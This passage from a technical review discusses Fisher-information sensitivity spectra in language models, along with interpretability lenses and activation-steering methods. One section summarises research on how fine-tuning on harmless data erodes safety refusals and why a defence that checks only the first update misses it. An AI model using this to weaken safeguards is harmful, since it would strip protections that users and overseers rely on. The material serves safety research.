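Softmax and layer normalisation together remove at most three directions out of 768, too few to collapse the spectrum. Softmax removes at most one, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves its output unchanged. Layer normalisation removes two, but the residual stream bypasses every normalisation except, usually, the final one before the unembedding. The activation just before that final normalisation therefore has two directions of exactly zero sensitivity.

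The final normalisation, however, affects the total sensitivity. Doubling the activation's spread around its mean leaves the normalised vector unchanged, so it halves every derivative and divides G by four. This lowers the total sensitivity without changing the effective rank.

### A confident prediction

The three-token model from earlier, with unembedding rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.2), gives all three tokens equal probability at the activation (0, 0), where the sensitivity along the first axis is 0.667. At (5, 0), the logits are 5, −5 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.9933, 0.00005 and 0.0067. The sensitivity along the first axis is the variance of 1, −1 and 0 under these probabilities, which is about 0.0068, or 98 times lower than at (0, 0).

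Sensitivity also becomes more concentrated in one direction, as the larger eigenvalue goes from 75 times the smaller one at (0, 0) to about 1,050 times at (5, 0). The leading direction turns from (1, 0) to about (0.98, −0.19), which is nearly parallel to the difference between the rows of A and C. This happens because token B has become so improbable that the output is in effect a distribution over A and C.

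The first axis still matters. Moving the activation from (5, 0) back to (0, 0) turns a 99% prediction into a three-way tie, a change of about 1.06 nats. The quadratic formula gives ½ × 25 × 0.0068, or about 0.085 nats, which is 12 times too small. For the opposite move, from (0, 0) to (5, 0), the formula gives 8.3 nats, but the true value is 3.9.

Confidence can narrow the spectrum even when many alternatives remain. If 101 tokens are equally likely and their unembedding rows are perpendicular and equally long, H has 100 equal eigenvalues. Suppose instead that one token has 99% of the probability and the other 100 share the remaining 1% equally. Each alternative then contributes sensitivity mainly along the difference between its row and the likely token's row. Because all 100 differences contain the likely token's row, one direction, which changes that token's logit relative to all the others,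 carries half the total sensitivity, and 99 directions share the other half. The participation rank drops from 100 to about 4, and the entropy effective rank drops from 100 to about 20.

### Saturated units

A unit *saturates* when its output stops changing with its input. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a derivative of zero for every negative input. The tanh function levels off as its output approaches −1 or 1.

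Suppose an earlier layer of the three-token model passes its first entry through tanh and leaves the second unchanged. If that layer's activation is (3, 0), the final activation is (0.995, 0). The model is far from certain, with probabilities of 0.66, 0.09 and 0.25, and its sensitivity along the first axis, measured by H, is still 0.43. But the slope of tanh at 3 is only 0.0099, and G contains the square of that slope, so the sensitivity at the earlier layer is about 0.00004. Moving the earlier activation to (0, 0) changes the prediction by 0.26 nats, while the quadratic formula gives only 0.0002.

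The residual stream limits this effect in a transformer. The Jacobian of each attention or MLP step is the identity matrix plus the component's own Jacobian. If the component saturates, its Jacobian drops to zero, so the step no longer amplifies a perturbation but still passes it on unchanged.

### Learned invariance

Training should produce some insensitivity. A model that answers questions well gives the same answer whether or not the question includes "please", so its later layers must shrink the difference between the two activations or map it to directions that don't affect the output. In such cases, low sensitivity reflects something the model has learned to ignore.

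To look for directions of this kind, Tanvir and Zhong rewrote each input in two ways, with some versions preserving its meaning and others changing it. They averaged the Fisher matrices over each group, giving F_same and F_changed, and searched for directions v that maximise

vᵀF_changed v / vᵀ(F_same + εI)v

The small constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero. A high ratio means that the output responds to v more strongly around inputs with a changed meaning than around paraphrases. Directions with a high ratio reportedly separate meaningful from superficial changes better than directions chosen by variance.

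Both matrices measure the response to a small perturbation around an already paraphrased input, not the effect of paraphrasing itself. A direction could score low at every paraphrase even if paraphrasing never moves the activation along it. Tanvir and Zhong therefore treat stability under actual rewrites as a separate question and test it on variants they did not use to find the directions. A claim of invariance is best supported by two paraphrases whose activations are far apart but whose outputs are almost the same.

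### Too few samples, or a low-rank estimator

An estimate built from a few gradients can show only a few directions. In Tanvir and Zhong's method, the rank of the averaged matrix cannot exceed the number of inputs times the number of tokens kept per input, so five inputs with ten tokens each give at most 50 directions.

The effect is large even when the true matrix has no concentration at all. Suppose the output is equally sensitive to all d directions, and a researcher estimates the matrix from n independent random gradients. The participation rank of the estimate is then about

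nd / (n + d)

For the same model, the measured participation rank rises with the number of gradients used. With 4,096 dimensions, 100 gradients give a rank of about 98, so 2.4% of the directions appear to carry the sensitivity. Using 200 gradients gives a rank of 191, and using 1,000 gives 804.

Restricting the calculation to a small subspace similarly limits the effective rank it can find. Wang and colleagues report median effective ranks below 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions in two 8-billion-parameter models, but their 50-dimensional subspace capped the result at 1.2%. The same cap would have hidden the effective ranks above 100 that the exact calculation found in the later layers of GPT-2 Small. The apparent drop from 17% of dimensions in GPT-2 Small to about 0.1% in the larger models therefore reflects differences in method as well as differences between the models.

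If the procedure found the 50 leading directions accurately, none of the 4,046 discarded directions can be more sensitive than the weakest one it kept. The ratio between the largest and smallest retained eigenvalues therefore limits the discarded directions' combined share of the sensitivity. The last column gives this upper limit for each layer, calculated from the layer's median ratio.

| Model and layer | Median effective rank | Largest ÷ smallest retained eigenvalue | Most that the discarded directions could hold |
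|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 8 | 4.3 | 12,000 | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 5.6 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B, 24 | 4.5 | 3,900 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, 6 | 3.2 | 120,000 | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 4.5 | 18,000 | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, 27 | 6.1 | 2,900 | 58% |

The actual shares are probably well below these ceilings, because eigenvalues usually keep falling. Even so, if only 20% of the sensitivity at layer 8 of Llama-3-8B were spread evenly over the discarded directions, the effective rank would be about 28 instead of 4.

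The measured values are still evidence of concentration. A spectrum that falls as one over rank has an effective rank of 431 in 4,096 dimensions, and keeping only its first 50 directions reduces that to 24. The two models' measured effective ranks were between 3 and 6, so their leading eigenvalues fall faster than one over rank. The evidence is strongest for layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, where the discarded directions can hold almost none of the sensitivity.

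*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of speech recognition, had an even lower ceiling. It fine-tuned three models on five Chinese dialects and computed one gradient per dialect at each of 391 updates, so the participation rank could only lie between 1 and 5. The rank rose quickly to nearly 5 and stayed there in the runs that converged, but stayed low or fluctuated widely in the runs that failed. This may be a useful warning sign during training, but a value near 5 can't show how many directions there are beyond five. A low value can mean either that the gradients point in similar directions or that some are much longer than others, because the calculation keeps their lengths. For example, five perpendicular gradients give a value of only 2.0 if one is three times as long as each of the others.

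### Collapse of activation variance

Papers also use "collapse" to mean a loss of variety in the activations themselves. This appears in the activation covariance Σ, which describes how activations vary across inputs. Σ can become concentrated in fewer directions without the sensitivity matrix doing so, and vice versa.

| Activations vary along | Output is sensitive to | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
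| Many directions | Many directions | No collapse of either kind |
| Many directions | Few directions | The activation carries distinctions that this prediction doesn't need, though later tokens may |
| Few directions | Many directions | The inputs are too alike, or the model represents them too similarly, to use much of what the output could respond to |
| Few directions | Few directions | The meaning depends on whether they are the same directions |

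For the last row, the quantity to check is ½ tr(GΣ), the approximate effect in nats of the activations' ordinary variation. If G and Σ are both diag(1, 0.001), the activations vary mostly along the direction that affects the output most, and the result is 0.5 nats. If Σ is instead diag(0.001, 1), both spectra are unchanged but the result is 0.001 nats. The output then hardly changes from one input to the next, although perturbing the activations along the first axis would change it a lot.

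Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, studied how activations narrow during *post-training*, the rounds of further training that turn a general text predictor into an assistant. After each round, they ran the same 12,000 texts through the model and computed the effective rank of the activation covariance divided by its number of dimensions. They also gave each version of the model a small, fixed amount of training on a new task and recorded its score.

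| Stage | Score on the tasks it trained for | Effective rank of activations | Score on a new task after brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Code | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

The paper concludes that narrower activations predict greater difficulty learning the next task. The figures fit this, but the evidence is weak. The table covers one sequence in one unnamed model family, without error bars, and anything else that accumulates from stage to stage would correlate with the falling score equally well. The paper lists suitable controls, such as changing the order of the stages, but its table of these controls gives expected interpretations instead of results.

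A second comparison covers four models and four kinds of training. In every model, the kind of training that narrowed the representation most also led to the lowest score on the new task. This consistency is encouraging, but the measure of narrowing combines several statistics, including overlap between successive weight updates.

Neither comparison measures how sensitive the output is to the activations, but Liu, Chen and colleagues report that safety training made the logits more sharply peaked. More confident predictions would reduce H, so sensitivity may have collapsed at the same time for a different reason.

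### Concentrated sensitivity and the loss of safety behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusal of dangerous requests. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute this to safety behavior being sensitive mainly to a few directions in weight space. They define the safety subspace as the span of the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix on safety data. A random update to billions of weights would have almost no component in such a small subspace, so they needed to explain why ordinary fine-tuning so often damages safety.

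Their explanation is that the fine-tuning gradient changes direction as the weights move. If g is the gradient at the start, the displacement after a short training time t is approximately

−t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

where ∇g is the matrix of derivatives of the gradient. The first term may lie entirely outside the safety subspace while the second reaches into it.

Suppose, for example, that a model has two weights, x and y. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, training starts at (0, 0), and safety depends only on y, falling by ½y². The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first update changes only x. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss, so training begins to change y too. After training time t, x is about t and y is about ½t². Safety has then fallen by about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. A defence that only checks whether the first update avoids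 y would not detect this.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version under three conditions: concentrated sensitivity, an initial gradient almost perpendicular to the safety subspace, and a second-order term that points into it. But their lower bound on the damage includes an error term that can grow as the cube of the total displacement. Early in training, displacement is proportional to t, so an error of order t³ could outweigh an effect of order t⁴. Proving the fourth-power law therefore requires a tighter bound on that error.

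The experiments involved fine-tuning two models on seven datasets. Another language model graded their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are the scores when fine-tuning changed all the weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
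| 100 instructions whose gradients resemble those of harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

To predict the damage, they computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each weight matrix, where Δ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights and F is the Fisher matrix on safety data. They first compressed Δ and F with a random projection to 4,096 dimensions. The score was high for the financial, medical and openly harmful data and much lower for the ordinary datasets. It did not clearly separate the 100 selected instructions from harmless data, although those instructions did nearly as much damage as the bad advice.

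The maths problems also fit the pattern poorly, because they belong to the low-overlap group but raised Qwen's score to 3.42, not far below the score for risky financial advice. The relationship also became unclear with LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA changes the leading directions, so the Fisher matrix from before fine-tuning becomes a poor guide.

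They estimated F from 100 safe answers, so its rank could not exceed 100. Equal sensitivity in all directions would have given about 100 roughly equal eigenvalues, so the steep decline they found is evidence that sensitivity is concentrated in fewer directions. It does not show that safety is unusually concentrated, because Thomas found steep gradient spectra on ordinary text as well. The overlap score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset that moves the weights further scores higher even if the update's direction is no more dangerous. Dividing the score by the squared length would separate the effect of direction from that of length.

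The experiments do not test the proposed mechanism. Springer and colleagues did not compute the second-order term because that would take too much computation. Overlap after training would also be high if the first gradient had pointed into the safety subspace.

### Rising rank under label noise

Mislabelled training data can make a Fisher spectrum spread out before it collapses. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, trained image classifiers on data in which they had replaced some labels with wrong ones. For each image they computed the loss gradient of the final layer,

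g = (p − e_y) ⊗ z

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, e_y has a 1 for the given label and zeros elsewhere, and z is the last activation with a 1 appended for the bias. They subtracted the average gradient, added up the outer products, and followed the effective rank of the result through training.

The effective rank rose while the network was memorising the wrong labels and fell once it had fitted them. The peak was 28.9 with clean labels and 97.1 when 60% of the labels were wrong. Bathula and Joshi also calculated how much the rank would drop without each image. Among the 100 images that contributed most at the peak, between 69% and 96% had corrupted labels, depending on the dataset and architecture. On a dataset with real human labelling errors, the figure was 94%.

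Slightly increasing one eigenvalue raises the effective rank exactly when that eigenvalue's share of the total is below one divided by the current effective rank. At an effective rank of 29, the threshold is 3.4%. Mislabeled images produce unusual gradients, which tend to fall along directions with shares below this threshold.

In these experiments, a low rank can mean either that the network has not yet begun to memorise wrong labels or that it has already memorised them. The rank falls in the second case because, as the network fits a label, p approaches e_y and the image's gradient shrinks towards zero.

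This matrix resembles the empirical Fisher with the average gradient subtracted, so it depends on the network's errors as well as its sensitivity. The rise in rank therefore reflects how varied the remaining errors are, and is not direct evidence that the output became sensitive to more directions.

### Telling the causes apart

Several inexpensive comparisons can separate these explanations. The table gives the result to expect if only one cause is at work.

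| Cause of the collapse | Jacobian of the logits | More samples or a higher-rank method | Same architecture, untrained | A step of ordinary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few possible outcomes | Also collapsed | No change | Still collapsed | Little effect in most directions |
| Confident prediction | Not collapsed | No change | Collapse disappears | Can have a large effect |
| Saturated units | Also collapsed | No change | Usually disappears | Can have a large effect |
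| Learned invariance | Also collapsed | No change | Collapse disappears | Little effect |
| Limited estimate | Depends on its method | Rank rises | Still collapsed | Can exceed the estimate |

Comparing the logit Jacobian with the Fisher matrix isolates the effect of confidence. In the three-token model, the logit Jacobian is the same at (0, 0) and (5, 0), while the Fisher sensitivity along the first axis falls 98-fold. In the tanh example, by contrast, the Jacobian itself changes, and its singular value along that axis shrinks from 1.41 to 0.014. The average logit should be subtracted before the comparison to remove any shift common to all logits.

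A researcher can test the estimate by doubling the number of samples and checking whether the rank rises. For the 8-billion-parameter models, keeping 200 directions instead of 50 would take about three times as much computation. A simpler test is to run the 50-direction method on GPT-2 Small, whose exact effective rank is known, and measure how far the method underestimates it.

Testing other prompts helps show whether the collapse comes from the model or the test set. If the effective rank rises steadily as predictions become more uncertain, confidence or the number of plausible tokens probably explains much of the collapse. A fair comparison between layers or models should therefore use prompts with similar uncertainty.

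An untrained network has learned no invariances, and its predictions are usually close to uniform. If its sensitivity subspace doesn't collapse, training must have caused the collapse in the trained network, but the logit Jacobian is still needed to distinguish invariance from confidence. If the untrained network gives the same low rank on the same prompts, the cause is more likely the architecture or the estimation method.

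Finite steps along a direction show whether its insensitivity is limited to the area near the starting point. The steps should go both ways and be about as long as the activation's normal variation along that direction. From (5, 0), a step of five units back to the origin changes the prediction by 1.06 nats, but an equal step outwards to (10, 0) changes it by only 0.027. A researcher who tested only the outward step would wrongly conclude that the first axis hardly matters.

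## How are sensitive directions given a meaning and put to use?

An eigenvector of the pullback Fisher matrix G can be used to predict how far a small push along it will move the output, but not what the direction represents. It is an unlabeled list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Researchers have looked for its meaning in the model's vocabulary, in pairs of inputs that differ in meaning, and in the text a model writes after a push. Others start from a concept they already know how to measure and use G only to choose a step that changes that concept with few side effects.

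### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which ties directions to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the calculation. For each layer, they averaged the Jacobian of the final activation over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J̄ = average of ∂z_t′ / ∂h_t, over all positions t, all t′ ≥ t, and all prompts

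Here h_t is the activation at position t, and z_t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. Each token y has a lens vector, v_y = J̄ᵀ w_y, where w_y is its unembedding row. Ignoring the final normalisation, this is the direction that raises the token's logit fastest on average, immediately or later in the text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J̄, apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

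Averaging signed Jacobians across prompts is a poor way to measure total sensitivity, because effects that change sign between prompts cancel. This cancellation is useful for the lens, because the Jacobian of a single prompt combines a direction's general tendency to make the model say "spider" with effects specific to that prompt, and averaging removes most of the prompt-specific effects.

Two earlier methods also turn middle-layer activations into lists of tokens. The *logit lens* applies the unembedding directly, as if J̄ were the identity matrix. This works best near the end of the network. The *tuned lens* fits a linear map from the activation to the model's output. This map picks up anything that correlates with the output, so it tends to show the final answer instead of the steps that lead to it.

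The main test used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To exchange "spider" for "ant", the researchers computed the activation's coefficients on the two lens vectors, swapped them, and left everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping in a random alternative from the same category produced the answer that fit the alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

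Swapping the middle step, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed the number. If the first swap worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether the lens vectors matter more than other parts of the same concept's representation. For each middle step, they averaged the activations from many prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the middle steps. They split the result into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then repeated the swap on 90 questions.

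| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors of the two concepts | 60% |
| The part built from 25 lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coefficients held fixed | 6% |

The lens vectors accounted for less than half of the variance but carried most of the effect on the answer. This is stronger evidence than the spider example because the researchers found the concept without using the lens.

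A word can appear in the lens without the model using it. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language and author the model named, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. It wrapped lines of text at about the right length with no numbers in the lens, and numbers appeared only when a question required the character count.

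The method also gives vectors only to single tokens, so concepts that take several tokens to write have none, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Swaps worked poorly even for number words that are single tokens. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or it represents them along directions that don't match those words' vectors. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

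Independent replications have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports reproducing the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for reading, because ablating an imperfect vector leaves part of the concept in place. The reviewer also traces most of the lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to including later tokens in the average.

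*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, and at predicting each of the next five tokens. In most layers it ranked the correct token in the hundreds or thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43. The replication used at most 150 text sequences, but the reviewer found that ten short prompts were enough, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the failure. GPT-2 may be too small or too old to have the structure that the lens relies on, or the implementations may differ. *JLence*, a reimplementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, checked its Jacobians against finite differences, and they agreed to within 1–2%. A similar check on the GPT-2 code would help determine why the replication failed.

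### Contrasting changes of meaning with paraphrases

Tanvir and Zhong get their labels from pairs of inputs instead of the vocabulary. Their method, Fisher-IRG (September 2026), ranks directions by the ratio introduced earlier, the output's sensitivity around sentences with a changed meaning divided by its sensitivity around paraphrases. The leading directions solve a *generalized eigenproblem* in the two groups' average Fisher matrices:

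F_changed v = λ (F_same + εI) v

Apart from the small constant ε, λ is the ratio of the output's sensitivity around changed sentences to its sensitivity around paraphrases. Suppose the output has a sensitivity of 4 along one axis in both groups, and along a second axis a sensitivity of 1 around changed sentences and 0.1 around paraphrases. Ranking by sensitivity alone would put the first axis on top. The ratio is 1 for the first axis and 10 for the second, so ranking by λ puts the second on top because it is more selective, even though it is weaker.

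Tanvir and Zhong started from 1,800 sentences, each with 10 paraphrases and 64 versions that changed the meaning. For a sentence about a doctor who examines a patient and prescribes antibiotics, one paraphrase reorders the clauses and calls the doctor a physician, while one changed version has a nurse prescribing pain medication. They set some versions aside for testing and usually kept the 16 directions with the largest ratios. They applied the method to seven language models and three vision models.

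To test the directions, they split an activation into its component within the 16-dimensional subspace and the rest. They replaced one part with the corresponding part from another version of the sentence, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the original output.

| Part replaced | Source of the replacement | Language models | Vision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the 16 directions | Paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.002 |
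| Within the 16 directions | Changed meaning | 3.790 | 0.571 |
| Everything else | Changed meaning | 2.040 | 0.187 |

These are average divergences in nats. Replacing the activation's values along sixteen directions, out of several thousand, had more effect than replacing those along all the others together, but when the new values came from a paraphrase, the effect was almost zero. Because the test makes finite replacements between real activations, it is better evidence about meaning than the eigenvalues are. But the 2.04 nats in the last row show that much of what distinguishes the sentences lies outside the subspace. The language results cover 21 combinations of model and sentence group but only three different groups, and in one combination the advantage of the 16 directions was just 0.01 nats.

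A comparison with an earlier method shows how much of this comes from using Fisher information. The earlier method makes the same contrast with covariance matrices, which describe how activations move between versions of a sentence and ignore the output. Tanvir and Zhong measured the ratio of the effect of a changed meaning to the effect of a paraphrase inside each method's subspace. This ratio was typically 1.2 to 1.4 times as large for Fisher-IRG as for the covariance method in the language models, and 1.6 to 1.9 times as large in the vision models. The two methods chose almost unrelated directions. The average cosine between their subspaces was about 0.06 to 0.07 in the language models, close to the average of about 0.05 for two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space. Fisher-IRG's subspaces were also slightly more reproducible. The distance between subspaces estimated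 from different samples was 2–5% smaller than for the covariance method.

The directions were less useful for finding paraphrases. For each original sentence, Tanvir and Zhong ranked one held-out paraphrase against five changed versions by distance within each subspace.

| Representation | Paraphrase ranked first |
|---|---|
| Fisher-IRG, 16 directions | 88.5% |
| Full activation | 87.3% |
| Contrastive principal components, 16 directions | 84.1% |
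| Principal components, 16 directions | 82.9% |
| Random, 16 directions | 80.3% |
| Covariance contrast, 16 directions | 79.1% |

Fisher-IRG scores only 1.2 points higher than the full activation, and random directions already succeed 80% of the time. But it compresses the activation to 16 numbers without losing accuracy on this task, while the other 16-dimensional subspaces all lose some.

Fisher-IRG also labels a group of directions only broadly, as related to meaning, and doesn't identify one for "doctor" and another for "antibiotics". What counts as meaning depends on the rewrites, so a different set could give different directions. The model may also predict the next word more or less confidently in changed sentences than in paraphrases, which would alter the Fisher matrices for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

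### Searching for the largest change

MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", needs neither labels nor pairs of inputs. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, used a single prompt and trained a vector θ to change later activations as much as possible. One version of the objective is to

maximise Σ_t ‖a_t(θ) − a_t(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

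where a_t(θ) is the activation at position t of a later layer after θ has been added at every position of an earlier one. The length R is fixed in advance. A gradient search finds θ, and a researcher learns what it does by reading the text that the model generates with θ in place.

For a very small R, the later activations change by about Jθ, where J is now the Jacobian from the earlier layer to the later one. The best θ is then the Jacobian's leading singular vector. With a longer vector, the search can also use effects that the Jacobian doesn't capture. Suppose a push of length x along one axis changes the later layer by 2x, and the same push along another axis changes it by x². At length 0.1 the changes are 0.2 and 0.01, but at length 5 they are 10 and 25, so the search switches to the second axis, where the derivative at the starting point is zero.

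The vectors can also affect the model's output on prompts they weren't trained on. One vector, which Mack and Turner trained on a single arithmetic problem, made the base version of Qwen-1.8B reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. Random vectors of the same length mostly led to uninteresting rephrasings, so length doesn't explain the result. In a week-long student project, *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, two people trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using one prompt and found that several corresponded to recognisable features. The researcher still has to pick out the interesting vectors, and a description based on reading the output needs testing on new prompts, as in the arithmetic example.

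A simpler calculation may be able to replace this search. For the objective above, the matrix of second derivatives at θ = 0 is 2JᵀJ, so its leading eigenvectors are the Jacobian's leading singular vectors. Mack tried the first few on one prompt in Qwen-1.8B and found that they did nothing interesting at any length. But *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) reports that singular vectors came close to MELBO when judged by changes in the logits and fell slightly behind when judged by generated text, while using a fraction of the computation. Both methods steered more strongly than a standard method based on differences between average activations. The prompts may explain the disagreement, since the 2026 study found steering directions most easily on prompts where the model faces a decision, and Mack tested only one prompt.

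Many different directions can also produce the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) started from a MELBO vector that made a model write code and found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors with very similar effects. Finding one of these vectors therefore doesn't identify the direction in which the model represents code. MELBO's objective also doesn't require the steered activations to resemble those that occur in normal use.

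### Changing one concept with few side effects

Steering often starts with a *linear probe*, a vector β whose dot product with the activation measures a concept, such as whether the next word will be female. The usual method adds a multiple of β to the activation. This raises the probe's reading, but β was fitted to measure the concept and may not be the best direction for changing it.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, worked out the alternative for the final activation. Among all activations z at which the probe gives a chosen reading, they look for the one whose output distribution is closest in KL divergence to the original. The gradient of that divergence with respect to z is w̄(z) − w̄(z₀), the change in the probability-weighted average unembedding row. At the constrained minimum the gradient must be parallel to β, so

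w̄(z) = w̄(z₀) + tβ

for some number t. Park and colleagues call this *dual steering*. It adds the probe to the average unembedding row and then finds the activation that produces the new average. A small displacement δ changes w̄ by Hδ, where H is the output Fisher matrix, so for a small step δ = t H⁻¹β.

Suppose a model has only three possible next words after "He is my", and gives "father", "mother" and "friend" equal probability. Their unembedding rows are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the activation is (0, 0). The probe is the "mother" row minus the "father" row, which is (2, 0). The goal is to make "mother" nine times as likely as "father".

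| Final activation | father | mother | friend | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), no steering | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| (1.10, 0), adding the probe | 0.027 | 0.243 | 0.730 | 0.68 |
| (1.10, −1.69), dual steering | 0.067 | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.34 |

Both methods reach the ratio of nine to one, but adding the probe more than doubles the probability of "friend", because the row for "friend" also points along the first axis. Dual steering also moves along the second axis, which cancels this effect. It shifts the average row by a multiple of "mother" minus "father", and with these three rows that can happen only if probability moves directly between those two words.

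For a real vocabulary, Park and colleagues prove that dual steering disturbs unrelated content as little as possible if the concept *factorizes*, meaning that the same ratio applies to every pair, such as "father" and "mother" or "king" and "queen", and can change without affecting anything else. Real word pairs satisfy this only roughly. In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs towards forms ending in "s" in a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Adding the probe moved a large share of the probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

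Researchers usually steer in the middle of a network, though, and there the later layers come into play. In *FishBack*, Wang and colleagues carry both parts of the formula back through the Jacobian. The probe becomes q = Jᵀβ, the gradient of its reading with respect to the earlier activation, and H becomes G = JᵀHJ. They then minimise the predicted divergence ½ δᵀGδ among all steps that raise the reading by a chosen amount ρ, so that q · δ = ρ. The solution is

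δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

If G were the identity matrix, this would be a step along q. Multiplying by G⁻¹ divides q's component along each eigenvector of G by the corresponding eigenvalue. The step is therefore largest along directions that raise the probe's reading but have little effect on the output as a whole. This is nearly the opposite of MELBO, which looks for the greatest change.

Because the exact formula divides by G's eigenvalues, it would put most of the step into the insensitive directions, where the eigenvalues are tiny and the estimate is poor. Wang and colleagues add the median positive eigenvalue to every eigenvalue before inverting. For the 8-billion-parameter models, they work only within the 50 most sensitive directions, which excludes the insensitive ones.

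Even this corrected step could make very slow progress towards the concept, so they modify it. They fix each step's cosine with q (0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models) and take the rest of the step from the part of the corrected direction that is perpendicular to q. They take up to 30 of these steps. The experiments therefore test a mixture of the gradient and the Fisher correction, and the proof that the corrected step is optimal doesn't cover this mixture.

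### How well the Fisher correction works

Wang and colleagues steered three models from plain verbs such as "run" towards three other forms ("runs", "running" and "ran"). With each method, they brought the new form's share of the probability on those verbs to exactly 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. They compared the *off-target divergence*, the KL divergence between the original and steered distributions over all tokens outside the verb pairs. The table gives each method's median divergence relative to FishBack's, so a value above 1 means FishBack disturbed the other tokens less. It covers all four layers tested in GPT-2 Small and the early and middle layers of the larger models.

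| Comparison method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of average activations (CAA) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two prompts (ActAdd) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Probes on attention heads (ITI) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Trained edit of the activation (ReFT) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Fitted affine map (Representation Surgery) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack without the Fisher correction | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
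| Best of the five other methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The row without the Fisher correction is the most informative about G, because the correction is the only difference between that version and FishBack. It recomputes the gradient in the same way but steps only along q. In GPT-2 Small, it produced about 1.3 times FishBack's off-target divergence. The gap is modest but fairly consistent, since FishBack did better in 80% of cases. Much of FishBack's 6.5-fold advantage over ActAdd probably comes from adapting the direction to each prompt, which ActAdd doesn't do. Dividing one ratio by the other would not give the exact share, because the two come from different sets of cases.

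Each comparison includes only the cases in which both methods reached the required share. ActAdd did so for 13% of the targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so the comparison there covers at most 13% of the targets. On Qwen3-8B, the version without the Fisher correction reached between 23% and 36% of the targets, while FishBack reached between 68% and 75%. The correction therefore seems to help the model reach the target there as well as reduce side effects. But the 2.45 in the table comes from an unusual minority of cases.

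At the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, about three-quarters of the way through the network, FishBack was no longer significantly better than its version without the correction. Across all methods and verb forms, only 1 of 18 comparisons was significant in Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 in Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the eigenvalues of G, which are less unequal at those layers, so correcting for them helps less. In support, they found that the remaining gains at those layers occurred mainly where q lay along sensitive directions. GPT-2 Small didn't show this relationship, and at its deepest layer the correlation was reversed.

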